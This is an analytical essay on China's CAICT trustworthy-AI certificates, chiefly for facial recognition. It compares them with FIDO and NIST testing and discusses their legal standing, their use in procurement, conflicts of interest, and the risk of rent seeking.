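The best-documented use of the certificates is advertising. Tianyi Cloud announced that its appliance had passed three CAICT tests. It mostly called them tests and assessments, but in the headline it called the result an "authoritative certification" (权威认证).

On 3 December 2024, CAICT announced the first results of an assessment called Trusted AI Cloud. DingTalk, which belongs to the e-commerce company Alibaba, passed at "Advanced" level for the AI features in its business software. The company said that this was the highest rating in the standard and that DingTalk was the only trusted AI cloud application certified in China so far. The second claim is less impressive than it sounds, because these were the first results and it is unclear whether rivals failed or didn't apply.

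Certificates could also help buyers choose a supplier. Tianyi Cloud says one of its three tests helps companies pick a suitable appliance and another gives buyers a reference for comparing complete packages. This is a seller's account, and it does not show that any buyer used the tests that way.

In public tenders, certificates can count for more than price. On a scoring sheet for a software-testing contract, Beijing's housing provident fund offered 2 points for each of eight qualifications, such as laboratory accreditation and certified quality management, for a total of 16. Price was worth up to 10 points. The price score was 10 times the lowest acceptable price divided by the bidder's own price, so a bidder who charged twice the lowest price would lose 5 points, less than the 6 points that three extra certificates would add.

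CAICT's trustworthy AI certificate was not among the eight, which is unsurprising because the fund was buying testing services, not an AI product. No tender or company filing that cites a certificate from the early facial recognition or customer service batches is readily available, so the value of those certificates in procurement is unknown.

### Test report, voluntary certificate or legal certification?

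A test report describes how a laboratory tested a particular product and what it found. For example, iBeta (2026) tested a liveness detection app from Guangzhou Pixel Solutions between 17 February and 10 March 2026. Its letter gives the app's version, the phone's model and operating system, and the international standard for the test. It also gives iBeta's accreditation code, so readers can check whether the laboratory is qualified to do this work.

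A voluntary certificate is a statement that a product met a specification, and a firm can sell its product without one. The certificate's value depends on how demanding the specification is and who checked the product.

Certification in the legal sense (认证) is more tightly controlled. Under China's Regulations on Certification and Accreditation, a body needs the regulator's approval before it can certify anything. Some products must be certified, and the regulator designates who may certify them. In July 2021, the regulator published a list of such designations, with one body for passenger cars and another for motorcycle helmets, and allowed 15 working days for objections.

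CAICT's trustworthy AI certificates appear to have been voluntary. In its service guide, CAICT lists compulsory product certification among its general services, separately from the "assessment and testing" of trustworthy AI. Neither the guide nor Sheehan's account suggests that a firm needed a certificate to sell a facial recognition system. Advertising an assessment result as a "certification" does not change the result's legal standing.

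### How legal duties differ

The assessments are voluntary, but companies must comply with the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025). The administration, which regulates the internet, issued these rules jointly with the Ministry of Public Security, and they took effect on 1 June 2025. They apply to the use of facial recognition to process people's face data in mainland China.

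Article 4 requires the user of the technology to have a specific purpose and sufficient necessity, choose the method that least affects people's rights, and protect the data strictly. According to CSET's summary, face data should also stay on the device that collected it and not be sent over the internet, and people must have another way to prove their identity when they log in to apps and websites.

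These duties concern how an organisation uses facial recognition, while a certificate concerns a product. Suppose a company buys a certified face-matching system and makes it the only way to log in to its shopping app. The system might be accurate and hard to fool, as the certificate indicates, but the company would still be breaking the rule on alternatives. A certificate therefore can't show that every buyer will use the system lawfully.

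The measures also do not cover face data used for research and development or for training algorithms, which CSET calls a loophole. China's general law on personal information still applies to that work, but an assessor could fill the gap by asking more detailed questions, such as where the developer got its training pictures and whether the people in them agreed. It is unknown whether CAICT's assessors asked such questions in 2021.

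### What an outsider could check

Someone who saw a CAICT facial recognition certificate advertised in 2021 would have wanted to know which version had passed, what the error rates were and when the certificate ran out. The public entries in the FIDO Alliance's list of certified face verification products answer all three questions. These are two of them:

| | iProov | Candour |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Dynamic Liveness 9.0.3 | Candour-Biometrics 1.4.0 |
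| Laboratory | Ingenium Biometrics | TÜV Informationstechnik |
| False accept rate | 0.021% | 0.00% |
| False reject rate | 0.14% | 4.40% |
| Presentation attacks accepted | 0.00% | 1.76% |
| Expiry date | 24 January 2028 | 24 January 2028 |

Candour's and iProov's products hold the same level of certificate, but Candour's refused genuine users about 31 times as often in testing. It also accepted about 1 in 57 presentation attacks, while iProov's accepted none. Some of the difference may come from the tests, which two laboratories ran with different people and probably different fakes. A buyer who saw only that both products had passed would not know about these differences.

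FIDO's entries for iProov and Candour also leave out separate error rates for different groups of people, although the FIDO Alliance (2024) said when it launched the programme in May 2024 that the tests would cover bias as well as accuracy and liveness. Biometric Update reported that the certification of another company, Aware, covered fairness. A buyer worried about elderly customers would have to ask for the full results.

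NIST's vendor tests could have been a model for CAICT's facial recognition assessments, but FIDO's programme could not, because it began more than two years after CAICT's first batch. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* describes the tests as independent government evaluations of commercial and prototype technology, and NIST was publishing results for named Chinese companies well before 2021.

One of them was YITU, a Chinese AI company. Biometric Update's *YITU holds on to place atop NIST Facial Recognition Vendor Test leaderboard* reports that the company's leading algorithm in 2018 wrongly rejected 4 in 1,000 genuine matches on visa photographs when NIST set the threshold to allow one false match in a million. When the threshold allowed one false match in 10,000, the algorithm wrongly rejected 1 in 1,000. A bank and a phone maker could reasonably choose different thresholds.

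NIST's tests have also covered far more products than AIIA's first round did. In one round, more than 300 developers submitted 1,014 algorithms, according to *Who Has the Best Face Recognition?*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. For its 2019 report on demographic differences, NIST used more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people and found that most algorithms' accuracy varied between groups.

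NIST's tests are not a substitute for CAICT's, because an algorithm's score on visa photographs does not show whether someone can fool the finished app with a mask or whether the developer deletes old records. CAICT may have tested both. But Chinese vendors were willing to let NIST publish their error rates under their own names, so commercial secrecy is not a convincing reason for leaving such figures out.

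### Testers with ties to the firms

An assessment is less convincing if the people who design or run it have an interest in the result. AIIA's members include Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and the speech technology company iFlytek. Luong and Arnold explain that the alliance has ten working groups, including one on standardisation, that collect input from public and private partners. Members may therefore be able to influence the specifications for their own products.

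Vendors are useful participants because they know how their systems fail and which tests are feasible. They also draft national standards. The South China Morning Post reported that the facial recognition standards group led by SenseTime included Ant Financial, Tencent, Xiaomi and iFlytek. But a group of vendors may favour requirements that their products already meet.

CAICT has its own ties to vendors. Ant Group set up an alliance for online identity checks in 2015 with CAICT, Alibaba, Huawei, the telecoms company ZTE and Ping An Technology, according to Zhang Wu's slide presentation *安全摄像头的探索与实践* (2024). CAICT's service guide also lists advice on AI standards, technical research and industrial planning on the same page as the trustworthy AI tests. CAICT could therefore assess a company that also pays it for advice, although there is no evidence that it did so in these batches.

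DingTalk's rating shows how these ties can overlap. Its owner, Alibaba, is an AIIA member and helped CAICT found the identity alliance, and CAICT gave DingTalk the top rating in its first round. This overlap isn't evidence of favouritism, since a large company with good engineers is likely both to join industry bodies and to do well in tests. But without published scores, an outsider can't check whether DingTalk earned its rating on merit.

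CAICT's guide does not mention any safeguard against such conflicts, such as a rule that staff who advise a company may not assess its products. AIIA may have such rules, but no public version is readily available. The FIDO Alliance is also an industry body, so it faces a similar problem. It reduces this by using accredited outside laboratories, naming them beside each result and publishing the error rates.

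### Technical progress or rent seeking?

Sheehan argued that the certificates could speed up technical progress instead of turning into rent seeking. The argument depended partly on draft rules that another regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, had published in August 2021. These would require companies to be able to explain their recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see online. Sheehan expected CAICT to provide the tools or certifications for judging whether an explanation was adequate. Companies would then have a practical reason to invest in making their algorithms easier to interpret.

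Crude early tests would not rule this out. NIST ran its early FERET evaluations to measure progress in face recognition and find directions for research, and by 2019 it could compare error rates across demographic groups for nearly 200 algorithms. The Chinese tests have become broader too, as the Internet Society of China's 2025 standard shows. But the standard scores transparency as yes or no, so developers who already have an explanation of their algorithm have little reason to improve it.

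Public scores can also push firms to improve. YITU advertised that it had come first in NIST's test for the third time, and 39 new algorithms, including at least one from SenseTime, had entered since the previous round. A company in second place could see how far behind it was. A simple pass gives a firm no such incentive once it holds the certificate, although graded results such as DingTalk's "Advanced" give firms something to aim for.

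The evidence for rent seeking is also incomplete. CAICT could engage in it because it helps write specifications, tests products against them and sells advice, and firms value its name enough to put it in headlines. But its fees and pass rate are unknown. High fees and a pass rate near 100% would be a bad sign, though a high pass rate might also mean that firms fixed their products before applying.

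Because the assessments are voluntary, a firm that thinks the certificate is worthless can refuse to pay for it, which limits how much money CAICT could get from firms. That protection would weaken if public buyers began to award points for the certificate, as Beijing's housing fund did for other qualifications. A company might then need the certificate to win contracts, even if it had learned nothing about its product from the test.
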